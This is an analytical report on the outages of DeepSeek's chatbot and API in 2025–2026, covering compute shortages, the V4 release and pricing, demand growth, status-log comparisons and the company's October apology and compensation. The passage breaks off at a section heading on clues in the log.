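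Long conversations take more computing power because a model refers back to all the earlier text each time it writes a new token. To avoid repeating calculations, the servers keep intermediate results in the chips' memory, in a store called a KV cache. 南方都市报's *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026) explains that the cache grows as a conversation gets longer, and that idle conversations can keep occupying scarce memory. In a simple design, a conversation of 500,000 tokens needs 100 times the memory of one with 5,000. East Money's report on the outage, as summarized by Chinascope, also describes million-token contexts as a growing burden on computing power. It gives no figures for how many people used them, and most chats are surely far shorter.

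When the chatbot failed in late March, some developers guessed that DeepSeek was preparing its servers for V4. The first visible signs of a new version came on April 7, when a well-known programmer posted a screenshot of a test interface with three new modes, Fast, Expert and Vision, according to TechNode (2026). The screenshot came from a "gray-scale" test, in which a company shows a new version to a small share of users before everyone gets it.

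Two of the modes went live the next day. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek feature update sparks anticipation for V4 model* (2026) describes a quick mode for everyday questions and an expert mode for harder problems. Expert mode did not accept files, and users had to queue for it at peak hours. Many people suspected it was running a lightweight test version of V4.

They may have been right. When V4 came out, DeepSeek told people to try it through "Expert Mode" and "Instant Mode", so it probably designed the new interface with V4 in mind. That doesn't establish which model was answering on April 8, and it is even weaker evidence about March. DeepSeek could have tested V4 on a few chatbot users before the outage without anyone noticing, but none of these reports describes such a test.

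DeepSeek had still not given a public release date for V4. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told staff that the model would come in late April, according to unnamed sources cited in GMT8Press' *Liang Wenfeng internally announced that DeepSeek V4 will be released* (2026). The sources also correctly predicted that V4 would have more than a trillion parameters, a million-token context window and support for Huawei's chips.

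### What DeepSeek released in April

On April 24, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two open-weight versions, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). A preview lets the company use feedback before it settles on a final version (Muller, 2026).

| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in total | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 49 billion | 13 billion |
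| Size of the download | 865 GB | 160 GB |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| List price per million tokens of output | $3.48 | $0.28 |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. V4 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 3% in V4-Pro and 5% in V4-Flash. Each answer therefore takes far less computation than the total size would suggest, but the servers still have to hold the whole model in memory. V4-Pro is more than twice the size of V3.2, and Willison thought it was the largest open-weight model yet, ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1.

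V4 also has a new design that compresses earlier text and looks back at only part of it, which reduces the computing and memory that long conversations need. DeepSeek made the million-token window standard across its official services at the same time.

V4 was cheap for its quality. According to Gordon, OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens and Anthropic $25, while Moonshot charged $4 for Kimi. DeepSeek's technical report put V4 about three to six months behind the best closed models.

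V4-Pro uses 3.8 times as many parameters per token as V4-Flash, but its list price was 12 times as high. DeepSeek attributed the price gap to "constraints in high-end compute capacity", which also limited how much V4-Pro service it could offer, as Baptista reports.

Developers rarely paid that price, though. Within days DeepSeek was offering a 75% discount on V4-Pro until May 5, according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station WDEZ. The company later extended the discount to the end of May, and on May 22 it made the cut permanent, according to Zhang in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. The discount lowered the price from $3.48 to $0.87, about three times the price of V4-Flash. DeepSeek had said the price could fall once Huawei delivered its new machines in large numbers in the second half of the year. The cut came before then, so competition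 may have been a bigger reason for it than chip supply.

In the week of April 20–26 alone, four of DeepSeek's rivals released models, according to iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026). These were Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and a preview of Tencent's Hy3. DeepSeek followed its own preview with a final version of V4-Pro in August and with V4.1 Flash on September 10, according to 母's *DeepSeek宕机5小时* (2026).

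### Why chips were scarce

Chinese companies could not simply buy more of the best chips. The United States restricts what Nvidia, the leading maker, may sell to China. Beijing had blocked imports of the H20, until recently the most powerful chip Nvidia was allowed to sell there, and the stronger H200's regulatory status was unresolved, according to the trade publication Capacity. Huawei was the main alternative, but American controls on chipmaking equipment limited how many chips it could produce.

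V4 was part of an effort to make that alternative work. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to the model and did not share it with American chipmakers for tuning, although it had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers. On the day V4 was released, Huawei announced that its whole line of Ascend "supernodes", large clusters of linked chips, could run it. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that the adaptation was for inference, the work of answering users' requests.

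It is less clear how much of V4's training took place on Huawei chips. Gordon writes that DeepSeek said it had used them to train the model. Baptista reports more specifically that Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, and that DeepSeek did not disclose whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

Although DeepSeek supported Huawei's chips, it could not immediately get enough of them. DeepSeek warned that V4's throughput, or how much text it can process in a given time, would be limited until Ascend 950 supernodes shipped "at scale" in the second half of 2026. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its older Ascend 910C chips in 2026, twice as many as the year before, according to a Chinese report cited by the research firm TrendForce. The Ascend 950PR had been on the market since the first quarter, but production capacity was still the main bottleneck.

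DeepSeek, which belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, wasn't short of cash when it discussed a funding round with Tencent and Alibaba in April, according to Gordon. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek wanted investors mainly to help it keep its researchers.

This is good evidence that DeepSeek lacked high-end chips in late April. It is less direct evidence about the chatbot in March, because DeepSeek's warnings were about V4, a model it had not released at that point.

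### How fast demand was growing

On March 24, five days before the outage, Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, announced that the country was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day. *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (Cheng, 2026) reports this figure and those for early 2024 and the end of 2025. *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) gives the figure for early 2025, and 中国新闻周刊 reports the industry ministry's figure for June 2026.

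| Date | Tokens per day in China | Average monthly growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | – |
| Early 2025 | just over 1 trillion | about 21% |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | about 47% |
| March 2026 | more than 140 trillion | about 12% |
| June 2026 | 500 trillion | about 53% |

Demand rose 1,400-fold in a little over two years. In this series, percentage growth was slowest in the months just before the outage and fastest afterwards. The June figure comes from a different agency, which may count more broadly, so part of the spring jump may reflect a difference in what was counted. Even in the slow months, daily use rose by 40 trillion tokens, about forty times the whole country's daily use at the start of 2025.

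China has about 1.4 billion people, so 140 trillion tokens a day is about 100,000 per person, roughly the length of a novel. People typing questions into chatbots can account for only a small part of that, so most of the tokens must come from software that calls the models automatically.

AI agents are one such kind of software. An agent carries out a task in many steps, and one instruction from the user can lead to a whole series of calls to the model, as TechNode (2026) explains. Each call usually includes the record of the steps before it. Suppose that an agent needs 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The model then reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 40,000 at the last:

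2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens

A single question of the same length would take 2,000. Providers can process the repeated text with much less computation by reusing earlier calculations, but they need memory to store the results.

OpenClaw attracted the most attention of any agent that spring. It was so popular in China that the overseas edition of 人民日报 (2026), the *People's Daily*, mentioned the craze for "raising lobsters", the nickname for running it. Demand from abroad was growing as well. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, by Yang, reports that Chinese models passed American ones in weekly token use on OpenRouter in the first two weeks of March.

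China's total computing capacity for AI grew much more slowly, from 725.3 to 2,185 EFLOPS between early 2024 and June 2026, according to the ministry's figures in 中国新闻周刊. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Because token use grew 5,000-fold while capacity tripled, the magazine concludes that demand grew more than 1,600 times as fast as supply.

That ratio greatly exaggerates the shortage, because in early 2024 almost none of the capacity went to answering requests. A model needs roughly two calculations per active parameter for each token. For 500 trillion tokens a day on a model the size of V4-Flash, spread over the 86,400 seconds in a day, this gives:

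500 trillion × 2 × 13 billion / 86,400 ≈ 150 EFLOPS

This is about 7% of the capacity in June 2026. With a model the size of V4-Pro, it would be about 26%. For the 100 billion tokens a day of early 2024, the same calculation gives well under 1% with either model. The true shares are higher because chips rarely run at their rated speed when serving users, and long contexts require more computation. Companies also need many of the chips for training. A shortage by 2026 is therefore plausible, but it was far smaller than 1,600-fold.

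### How other companies coped

A company with too few chips can make users wait, charge them more or let some requests fail. Several of DeepSeek's competitors had openly chosen one of the first two by the end of March. Caixin's digest of its report on the outage gives these examples:

- MiniMax announced on March 19 that it would limit use of its new model at peak hours, after more traffic than it had expected.
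- Moonshot's free users had to wait considerably longer for answers from its Kimi assistant, while subscriptions rose.
- Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud's Bailian platform raised the prices of their programming packages or sold out of them.

The digest is AI-generated, so its details need some caution, and it is unclear on whether Zhipu or Alibaba Cloud raised prices, ran out, or both. But other sources support its general account. iResearch found that almost all API prices in China rose in April, and Gordon reports that Chinese developers were withdrawing unlimited-use subscriptions.

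By contrast, DeepSeek kept its prices low and did not tighten users' quotas, according to 中国新闻周刊. That made its services attractive to people whom other companies were turning away, although there are no figures for how many switched to DeepSeek in March. DeepSeek's chatbot was also free, so the company could not discourage use by raising its price.

DeepSeek later adopted similar measures. Its *Models & Pricing* lists peak-hour API rates that are twice the off-peak rates for text the servers have already processed. According to 母, the company said it charged more at peak hours to allocate resources better and make the service more stable. It also limited each account to 20 requests at a time during the trial of V4.1 Flash. In the same article, the commentator Tian Feng took both measures as signs that DeepSeek had little computing power to spare. In November, chatbot users reported daily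 limits and a maximum of about 40,000 characters per message.

### Did users grow by two-thirds and computing power by 8.3%?

On the day the outage ended, East Money published figures that appear to show a shortage of computing power at DeepSeek. According to Chinascope's summary, the chatbot's daily users rose from 120 million to 200 million in the first quarter of 2025, while its computing power grew by only 8.3%. East Money attributed the user figures to "publicly available data" and the 8.3% to unnamed sources.

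If the numbers were right, computing power per user would have fallen by 35% in three months:

1.083 / 1.667 = 0.65

But the user figures are far too high. *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告* (李, 2025) reports that the research firm iResearch counted 18.9 million devices that used DeepSeek in January 2025 and somewhat more than 100 million in March. A service cannot have more users on an average day than in the whole month. Users abroad, whom iResearch probably did not count, could explain the gap in January only if they outnumbered users in China several times over.

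East Money may have confused daily users with everyone who had ever tried the chatbot. 标普信评's *DeepSeek R1 来了，点亮数据中心行业新机遇* (2025) reports that DeepSeek passed 100 million users within seven days of R1's release. A running total like this could well have grown from 120 to 200 million during the quarter, but it would be a poor guide to server load, since many of those people tried the chatbot once and left.

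Published data don't allow a similar check of the 8.3%. East Money's sources didn't give the starting amount of computing power or the unit they measured it in. They could have meant all of DeepSeek's chips or only those that ran the chatbot.

Even if correct, a figure for early 2025 would reveal little about March 2026. In July 2026, 新浪AI前沿速递's *DeepSeek团队连续18次服务崩溃，对AI太凶真的会导致系统宕机？* (2026) gave the same two growth rates, 66.7% and 8.3%, for the second quarter of 2026. It is very unlikely that both recurred to the decimal. The article is labelled as AI-generated, and its main subject is whether rudeness to a chatbot can crash the servers.

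The new date makes the claim of 66.7% growth during the quarter even less believable. DeepSeek had about 129 million monthly users in June 2026, according to QuestMobile figures reported in *DeepSeek修好了，此前崩了近5小时* (刘, 2026). Growth of 66.7% would mean it had only about 77 million in March, after 135 million in December. QuestMobile's counts instead suggest a slow decline since the third quarter of 2025. If DeepSeek's chatbot was under more strain in March 2026 than the autumn before, the more likely reason is that each user was placing more demand on it.

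The July article called the July 2 failure DeepSeek's 18th of the year, and that count also spread. On October 15, 新浪科技's *DeepSeek崩了！实测提示“服务器暂时不可用* (2026) reported that day's failure as "at least" the 18th and blamed a severe imbalance between supply and demand, citing only "public information". By then DeepSeek's status page had recorded four more faults in October alone.

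## How do DeepSeek's other outages compare, and what has it said about them?

The outage of March 29–30 is still the longest known failure of DeepSeek's chatbot. The API was down for longer in January 2025, and in October 2026 both services failed at the same time for almost five hours on a weekday morning. DeepSeek apologized for the October outage and compensated its API customers, but did not tell them the cause. Of the outages below, DeepSeek has publicly named a cause only for the one that began in late January 2025.

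| Date (Beijing time) | Length | Services | Cause DeepSeek gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2025 | about 4 h | API | None |
| January 27, 2025 | at least 1 h 56 min | Chatbot | None |
| January 27–February 8, 2025 | 11 days 17 h | Both, degraded | "Large-scale malicious attacks" |
| May 13, 2025 | 1 h 39 min | Chatbot | None |
| August 11, 2025 | 1 h 44 min | Both | None |
| March 5, 2026 | 44 min | Chatbot | None |
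| March 10, 2026 | 1 h 16 min | Chatbot | None |
| **March 29–30, 2026** | **1 h 47 min, then 10 h 13 min** | **Chatbot** | **None** |
| April 22, 2026 | 1 h 3 min | API | None |
| May 8, 2026 | 33 min | Both | None |
| September 15, 2026 | about 3 h | Both, in part | None |
| October 15, 2026 | 4 h 52 min | Both | None |
| November 3, 2026 | 1 h 50 min | Both, in part | None |
| November 7, 2026 | 45 min | Both, in part | None |
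| December 1, 2026 | 14 min | Developer platform | None |
| December 4, 2026 | 6 min | Chatbot, degraded | None |

The 2025 figures come from IsDown's copies of the status log, and the March to May 2026 figures come from Pingoru's. The lengths for November and December come from IsAIDownNow. All the figures are incident lengths, not measured downtime.

The date of the September outage depends on the time zone. 凤凰网's *崩了近4小时，DeepSeek仍未修复，网友也崩溃了* (2026) and Yicai give September 15, but a second 凤凰网 article, published less than an hour after the first, gives September 14. Outage.Report's *Is DeepSeek down?*, which collects user complaints, received the first ones at 18:53 UTC on September 14, or 2:53 a.m. on September 15 in Beijing, when most people in China would have been asleep. These complaints came from the United States, Britain and Denmark, where it was afternoon or evening.

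### In what sense was March 30 a record?

According to Baptista, DeepSeek's public chat page had never had a major outage of more than two hours before Monday, March 30, 2026. The claim covers only the chatbot, and only incidents the status page labeled a "major outage." It fits the copies of the log, in which the chatbot failures of May 2025, August 2025 and early March 2026 all ended within two hours.

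The closest case is the afternoon of January 27, 2025. IsDown's copy shows that DeepSeek began investigating at 2:37 p.m. and announced a fix two minutes later. It was investigating again at 4:07 and posted a second fix at 4:33, 1 hour and 56 minutes after the first investigation began. The incident stayed open for some time after that, so it may well have lasted more than two hours. But the chatbot was supposedly working for the 88 minutes between the first fix and the second investigation, and DeepSeek may not have kept the "major outage" label on the incident throughout.

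DeepSeek's chatbot had 7 hours and 13 minutes of major outage on March 30, more than three and a half times the previous maximum of two hours. The overnight incident was open almost six times as long as the one in August 2025.

DeepSeek's API had already had longer outages. Baptista reports consecutive day-long API outages in late January 2025, when DeepSeek was at its most famous. Those fall within the period "since early 2025", so a headline calling the March 30 outage DeepSeek's longest in that period would be wrong unless it specified the chatbot.

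The March 30 incident was far from DeepSeek's longest. The company opened a longer one on its status page at 9:33 p.m. on January 27, 2025, announced three fixes over the next four days, and closed it on the afternoon of February 8. Three minutes later, it opened the 18-day incident described earlier. The page therefore showed an open incident for 29 and a half days, with only that three-minute break.

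Both incidents had "degraded performance" in their titles, so most existing users could probably still get answers, if slowly. But DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, and the people it turned away could not use the chatbot.

### Has any later outage been longer?

No known DeepSeek outage up to December 4, 2026, was longer than the one in March. The closest in length was on October 15, which 财新网's *DeepSeek服务异常近5小时 9月以来故障频出* (2026) reconstructs from the status page. At 8:11 a.m., the chatbot and the APIs of two models, V4-Pro and V4.1 Flash, began to slow down or partly fail. DeepSeek announced at 9:06 that it had found the cause. Two minutes later, the chatbot went down completely. DeepSeek had a fix in place at 12:49 p.m. and closed the incident at 1:04.

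The chatbot was therefore in major outage for at most 3 hours and 56 minutes, a little over half the March figure. The incident's title again understated the problem by calling the interruption "partial".

The October outage was the worse of the two for people at work in China, because it lasted all of a Thursday morning and the API failed too.

The other failures since March were shorter or milder. On April 20, an incident affecting only the chatbot's Instant Mode stayed open for 3 hours and 28 minutes, and Pingoru's copy lists it as "minor". The outage on November 3 began at 4:58 p.m. and lasted 1 hour and 50 minutes. Yicai's reporters could not use the chatbot at all, although the status page listed this as a partial outage too. Four days later, outages.live's *DeepSeek Web/API Partially Unavailable* (2026) recorded trouble with the chatbot, its search service and both APIs.

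December had been quieter. IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek outage on 1 December 2026* (2026) lists 14 minutes of downtime for the "DeepSeek Platform Service," probably the site where developers manage their accounts. The latest fault, at 6:29 a.m. Beijing time on December 4 (December 3 in UTC), slowed the chatbot for six minutes, according to IsAIDownNow.

None of these copies of the log covers June to August 2026, so the table could be missing a long outage from those months. Press reports are a poor substitute for the log. When Yicai cited an earlier "prolonged disruption" for comparison with the October 15 outage, it chose the three-hour outage in September and left out the much longer one in March. Still, a ten-hour outage would have locked out a large share of the roughly 129 million people who used DeepSeek each month by June, so it is unlikely to have gone unreported.

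### Why do the counts differ?

News reports have given several totals for DeepSeek's faults in 2026. They cover different periods and do not all count the same thing.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | January 1–May 8 | Every incident in the log | Pingoru |
| At least 10 | January 1–October 15 | Large-scale faults | 凤凰网, Yicai |
| 13 | September 1–October 15 | All faults, mostly degraded performance | 财新网 |
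| 8 | October 2–November 3 | Faults on the status page | 中国新闻周刊 |

The most widely repeated figure, "at least 10", is also the least clear. Yicai's first report, on October 15, described these as incidents "ranging from service outages to performance degradation". That can't be a full count, because Pingoru's 16 and 财新网's 13 already add up to 29, not counting the summer. The next day, Yicai called them ten "major outages" and mentioned the slowdowns separately, which is much more plausible.

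Six of Pingoru's 16 incidents have titles that call a service "not available" or "abnormal", without the word "performance". Adding the four partial outages that 财新网 counts from September to mid-October gives exactly ten. If reporters counted this way, they left out DeepSeek's longest chatbot outage, on the night of March 30, because DeepSeek titled it a performance problem. The match could also be a coincidence, since DeepSeek had at least one fault in the summer, on July 2, that may belong in the total.

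The figure also stopped being updated. On November 3, 凤凰网 was still reporting "at least 10", which was true but no longer very informative, because DeepSeek had logged three more faults since mid-October, including that day's.

The count of 13 faults since September does not quite match the other counts either. 凤凰网 found six in September, and the dates in 中国新闻周刊 give five for the first half of October (one each on the 2nd, 8th and 15th, and two on the 12th), for a total of 11. The other two may be minor slowdowns that one outlet counted and another skipped.

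Even copies of the same log differ. IsDown lists 55 outages since May 2024, including seven from February 28 to April 22, 2026. Pingoru lists ten for the same weeks. IsDown omits the ones on March 18, March 31 and April 20, though Pingoru rates the March 31 outage "major". IsDown also dates the March 5 outage to March 4 because it uses American time.

The number of faults is a poor guide to reliability because faults differ so much in length. The eight faults reported by 中国新闻周刊 include one that lasted nine minutes, on October 20, and one that lasted almost five hours. The share of time the service worked is a more useful measure.

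### How available was the service in the autumn?

From August to October 2026, DeepSeek's status page showed availability of 99.46% for the V4.1 Flash API and 99.74% for the V4 Pro API, according to 中国新闻周刊. The magazine calculates that these rates would mean 47.3 and about 22.8 hours of failure a year. The "47 hours" in its subheading, "8 faults, 47 hours", is the yearly figure for V4.1 Flash, not the combined length of the eight faults.

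The three months have 92 days, or 2,208 hours, so the downtime they actually imply is much smaller:

V4.1 Flash: 0.54% × 2,208 h ≈ 11.9 h

V4 Pro: 0.26% × 2,208 h ≈ 5.7 h

The Flash API seems to have been down twice as long as the V4 Pro API, which is odd because the reported outages usually hit both. The difference may be due to V4.1 Flash's release date of September 10. If its record began that day, the percentage covers 52 days rather than 92, and the downtime falls to about 6.7 hours, close to V4 Pro's. If DeepSeek instead carried over the record of the older V4 Flash, the Flash API was down for several hours when V4 Pro was not.

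The API had become less reliable since the spring. Its uptime was 99.95% over the 90 days to late April. Compared with that period, the share of time lost was about five times as high for V4 Pro and eleven times as high for V4.1 Flash. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek may have moved its status page to software that counts partial outages differently. The page's component names and standard wording have changed since March.

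Neither percentage covers the chatbot. Its autumn figure would include the complete failure on October 15, but 中国新闻周刊 doesn't give it.

Use of DeepSeek's models was growing quickly at the same time. On OpenRouter, V4 Flash processed 7.22 trillion tokens in the week of July 27–August 2. Twelve weeks later, its successor, V4.1 Flash, processed 33.6 trillion in a week, which is average growth of about 14% a week.

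The magazine also reports that V4.1 Flash's total had risen by 801% in a single week, which is doubtful. That would mean the model processed only 3.7 trillion tokens the week before, about half of what V4 Flash had processed in July. A five-hour outage in the earlier week would explain very little of the increase. The twelve-week comparison is more reliable, though OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of people who use DeepSeek directly.

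### What DeepSeek said before October

DeepSeek used to write more on its status page. On January 27, 2025, it posted that staff were "striving" to restore the API, and at 2:21 p.m. it announced, "The V3 API is finally back, Happy Chinese New Year!" IsDown has copies of both posts. In May 2025, DeepSeek warned that chat histories might not load. In August, it told users that service was gradually recovering, and 44 minutes later that most of it was back, according to IsDown.

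None of these notes gave a cause except the one DeepSeek (2025) posted at 12:19 a.m. on January 28, 2025, saying it was limiting registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services. It repeated the notice that afternoon. According to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*, the company did not respond to questions about where the attacks came from.

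DeepSeek posted the notice under the incident that began on Monday evening, to explain why it was limiting registrations. Both the API and the chatbot had already had outages that day. DeepSeek may have meant to blame the attacks for those earlier outages too, but it didn't mention the outages in the notice.

By March 2026, DeepSeek had dropped the personal notes and used only the stock sentences. Baptista describes the lack of a stated reason as company protocol. DeepSeek also gave no reason for a ten-minute slowdown, so its silence about March 30 is poor evidence that it had something unusual to hide. The March outage was unusually long, so people expected more of an explanation.

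### The October apology

DeepSeek's response to the October 15 outage began similarly. During the outage it posted updates only on its status page, which 凤凰网 described as hard to find, and it did not answer Yicai's questions about the cause. But that afternoon it published a letter to users on its developer platform. 华尔街见闻, a financial news service, carried the text in *DeepSeek发布补偿通知* (2026) at 5:54 p.m., almost five hours after DeepSeek's service recovered.

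杨 (2026), in *服务中断近5小时，DeepSeek今日致歉*, also reproduces the letter in full. In the first of its two paragraphs, DeepSeek apologizes for the failure, which it says lasted from 8:11 a.m. to 1:04 p.m. It says it has begun a full review and overhaul of the service's stability, will find and remove "single-point dependencies" (单点依赖), and will resolutely prevent a repeat. A single-point dependency is a part with no substitute, whose failure stops everything that relies on it.

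As compensation, DeepSeek automatically credited each account with the full amount spent on the API from October 8 to 14. It applied this credit to charges before drawing on the customer's own money.

That was generous for an outage of under five hours. A customer with steady use got back around 34 times what they would normally have spent in that time. Credit costs DeepSeek less than a cash refund because customers can spend it only on DeepSeek's services. But the extra use still takes computing power, and DeepSeek had little to spare.

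Credits under the formula bore little relation to the harm the outage caused. A company that launched its product on the morning of the outage got no credit, while one that had used the API heavily the week before got a large credit despite not using it at all on October 15.

DeepSeek did not mention the chatbot in the letter, although the chatbot was the service that failed completely. The letter appeared on the developer platform, so it was presumably meant for API customers. Users of the free chatbot seem to have received no apology of their own in October or March.

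Customers who received the credit welcomed it. *好的公关应该是怎样的？* (2026), a column on 虎嗅网, praised it as a model of public relations. During the outage, customers had complained that people who pay the water bill deserve to know why the water stopped. After the credit arrived, they called it "whale coupons", after DeepSeek's logo, and some joked that they would like a five-hour outage every week. The column puts the largest credits for businesses at 80,000 to 100,000 yuan, far above the 1,000 yuan or so that individual users had posted, but gives no source for the figure.

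For a business that depends on the API, the weak point of the arrangement is that DeepSeek never had to explain itself, which the columnist regards as clever. The credit compensated customers for one bad morning, but a customer who doesn't know what failed can't judge whether it will fail again, or whether a second supplier is worth the cost. DeepSeek could evidently have told them more, because it had announced at 9:06 a.m. that it knew the cause, and by the time of the letter it had fixed the fault.

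Some customers used DeepSeek through another company's products. Tencent Cloud sells AI assistants, WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy, that can run on DeepSeek's models. To compensate for a fault it attributed to DeepSeek's model service, it returned the points that affected users had spent on DeepSeek in the same week and gave 500 more to every user of the domestic versions, as 财联社 reported in *腾讯云发布DeepSeek异常的补偿方案* (2026).

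DeepSeek's promise to "resolutely" prevent similar problems did not hold for long, at least if it covered outages in general. DeepSeek had short faults five and twelve days later, and on November 3, 19 days after the promise, the chatbot and both APIs again failed together. An overhaul of this kind can take months, so the November outage doesn't prove that DeepSeek had neglected it.

### Did DeepSeek have to explain?

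DeepSeek probably had no duty to explain the March outage publicly. Free online services rarely promise a level of availability, let alone an explanation of each failure. Even in its October letter to paying customers, DeepSeek did not mention any contractual right to compensation, so the credit looks like goodwill.

DeepSeek may have had to tell the authorities. China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on November 1, 2025. They cover hardware and software faults as well as attacks, and sort incidents into four grades of severity. Companies must report incidents in the top three. A company that doesn't run critical infrastructure has four hours to notify its province's cyberspace office. It must also file a report analyzing the cause within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

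It is unclear whether the March 30 outage met the threshold. The grade depends partly on how many people in an area have their work or daily life disrupted. DeepSeek's 135 million monthly users were about a tenth of China's population, but only some of them would have tried the chatbot that night, and many could switch to a rival. There is a stronger case that the October 15 outage met the threshold, because it happened during working hours and also stopped other companies' products.

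If DeepSeek had to report the March outage, officials should have received its explanation by about the end of April. The measures don't require companies to publish such reports, so the public might not know that one existed.

A stock listing could lead DeepSeek to disclose more. 中国新闻周刊 reports that the company raised another 105.5 billion yuan in October, at a valuation of 615.5 billion, from nearly 30 investors including Tencent and the battery maker CATL. DeepSeek was also preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, with CITIC Securities as its sponsor. It planned to apply at the end of 2026 at the earliest and to list in 2027, so in early November there was no prospectus to check for an explanation.

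A prospectus has to describe the risks that matter to investors, and the exchange publishes its questions to applicants along with their answers. Frequent outages would be an obvious subject for both. Huang Lichong, president of the investment firm 汇生国际资本, told the magazine that investors would sooner or later reconsider DeepSeek's high valuation if the service stayed unstable, and that the listing would be the real test. An investor in Hong Kong was less worried, and thought the outages came from rapid growth and would be solved by more capacity. Both were thinking of the failures since October, which affected paying customers. DeepSeek could satisfy investors like these without saying anything more about its free chatbot's outage in March.

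## What caused the outage?

DeepSeek has not disclosed the cause. It had not commented when Liao and Liu reported the recovery on March 30, and no later statement about the outage is known as of early December 2026. The evidence best fits a fault in a part of the system that only the chatbot uses, such as the conversation database or the login service. A software change may have caused the fault. A simple shortage of computing power fits the evidence poorly, because the chatbot was down through the quietest hours of the Chinese night and recovered as Monday's traffic was building.

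Baptista mentions malfunctioning servers and update bugs as common causes of such outages. Developers quoted by Caixin at the time suspected a system update before a new model, changes to the architecture behind the chatbot, or a surge of users. More than one of these explanations could be right. For example, an update can damage a database, and users who keep pressing "Retry" can then overload it while staff try to repair it.

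### What happens to a message

Each message to a chatbot passes through several systems. DeepSeek has described only the last of them in any detail. The earlier steps below are ones that any large chatbot needs, though DeepSeek may use different names for them.

1. The app or web page sends the message to a gateway, a group of servers that receives incoming traffic. The gateway checks that the user is logged in and can turn requests away when there are too many.
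2. The chat service finds the conversation in a database, saves the new message and joins it to the earlier ones.
3. A scheduler sends the combined text to a group of model servers that has room for it.
4. The model servers read the text and write the answer one token at a time. The answer goes back to the user as it appears, and the chat service saves a copy.

A developer's program identifies itself with a secret key and sends the whole text with every request, so the API needs no ordinary login or stored conversations. A fault in the first two steps can therefore stop the chatbot while the API keeps working, but one in the last two would normally affect both, unless DeepSeek keeps separate model servers for each.

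The error messages that users reported are some help in locating the fault:

| What users saw | Where the fault could be |
|---|---|
| The page did not open | Web servers or gateway |
| "Please check your network and try again" | Anywhere that kept a reply from arriving in time |
| "Server busy" | Chat service, scheduler or model servers |
| New chats failed to start | Conversation database, or any later step |
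| Answers broke off | Network connections, chat service or model servers |

Together, the reported failures cover the whole route a request takes. This is common in a bad outage, because when one system stops responding, the systems waiting for it fill up and fail too. The failed new chats reported by CnTechPost are perhaps the most useful clue. They could point to the database, which has to save a new record when a user starts a chat but only has to read one when a user opens an old chat. But an overloaded model server would also keep a new chat from getting an answer, and no report covers whether old chats still opened.

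### The model servers

In early 2025, DeepSeek published an overview of its model servers, which the anonymous blog DeepSeek AI Insights reproduces in English as *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). In the 24 hours to noon on February 28, 2025, the V3 and R1 models ran on about 227 servers on average and 278 at the peak. Each server had eight Nvidia H800 chips, or about 2,200 chips at the peak. Over those 24 hours, the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens across the website, app and API.

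The servers work in groups. Both models are mixtures of experts, and DeepSeek spreads the experts over many chips, so the chips have to exchange data at every step. A group that reads incoming text had four servers, and a group that writes answers had 18. The overview also gives enough figures to estimate how many writing groups there were. Writing 168 billion tokens a day means about 1.94 million a second, and one server wrote about 14,800 a second:

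1,940,000 / 14,800 ≈ 131 servers, or about seven groups of 18

(The blog gives the rate per chip, but its totals are consistent only if the rate is per server.) With seven groups, DeepSeek would have lost about a seventh of its writing capacity if one had failed. Users would have noticed slower answers, but the chatbot would not have gone down for a night.

More detail came in October 2026, when DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？* examines the code. The chips in a writing group, by then 64 to 128 of them, must stay synchronized. Before a group that handles both jobs switches from writing to reading, its chips vote, and any chip with nothing to read performs an empty step so that the others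 don't have to wait for its data. This is efficient, but a single stalled chip can hold up its whole group.

The servers also depend heavily on the KV cache, which stores earlier calculations. In February 2025, 56.3% of the text that DeepSeek's models read came from this cache. By December 2026, the share was 97.2% in DeepSeek's measurements on Huawei chips, for requests that averaged 98,400 tokens, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026).

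If the store fails, the servers have to calculate everything again. The work of reading then grows by this factor:

- at 56.3%: 1 / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 2.3 times
- at 97.2%: 1 / (1 − 0.972) ≈ 36 times

The figure for March 2026 was presumably between the two. The later measurement probably reflects people chatting less than it reflects software agents, which repeatedly send the same long text. Still, a service with plenty of chips on an ordinary day can be badly short of them minutes after it loses its store.

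The code DeepSeek has published can't show what caused the March outage. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released its production code for Huawei's chips in early December. But Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute told 科技日报 that several parts of the live service were still not fully public, including the shared store and the system that balances load between copies of a model. The release also did not include the login service or the conversation database, and it describes the system as it was months after the outage.

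### Clues in the log

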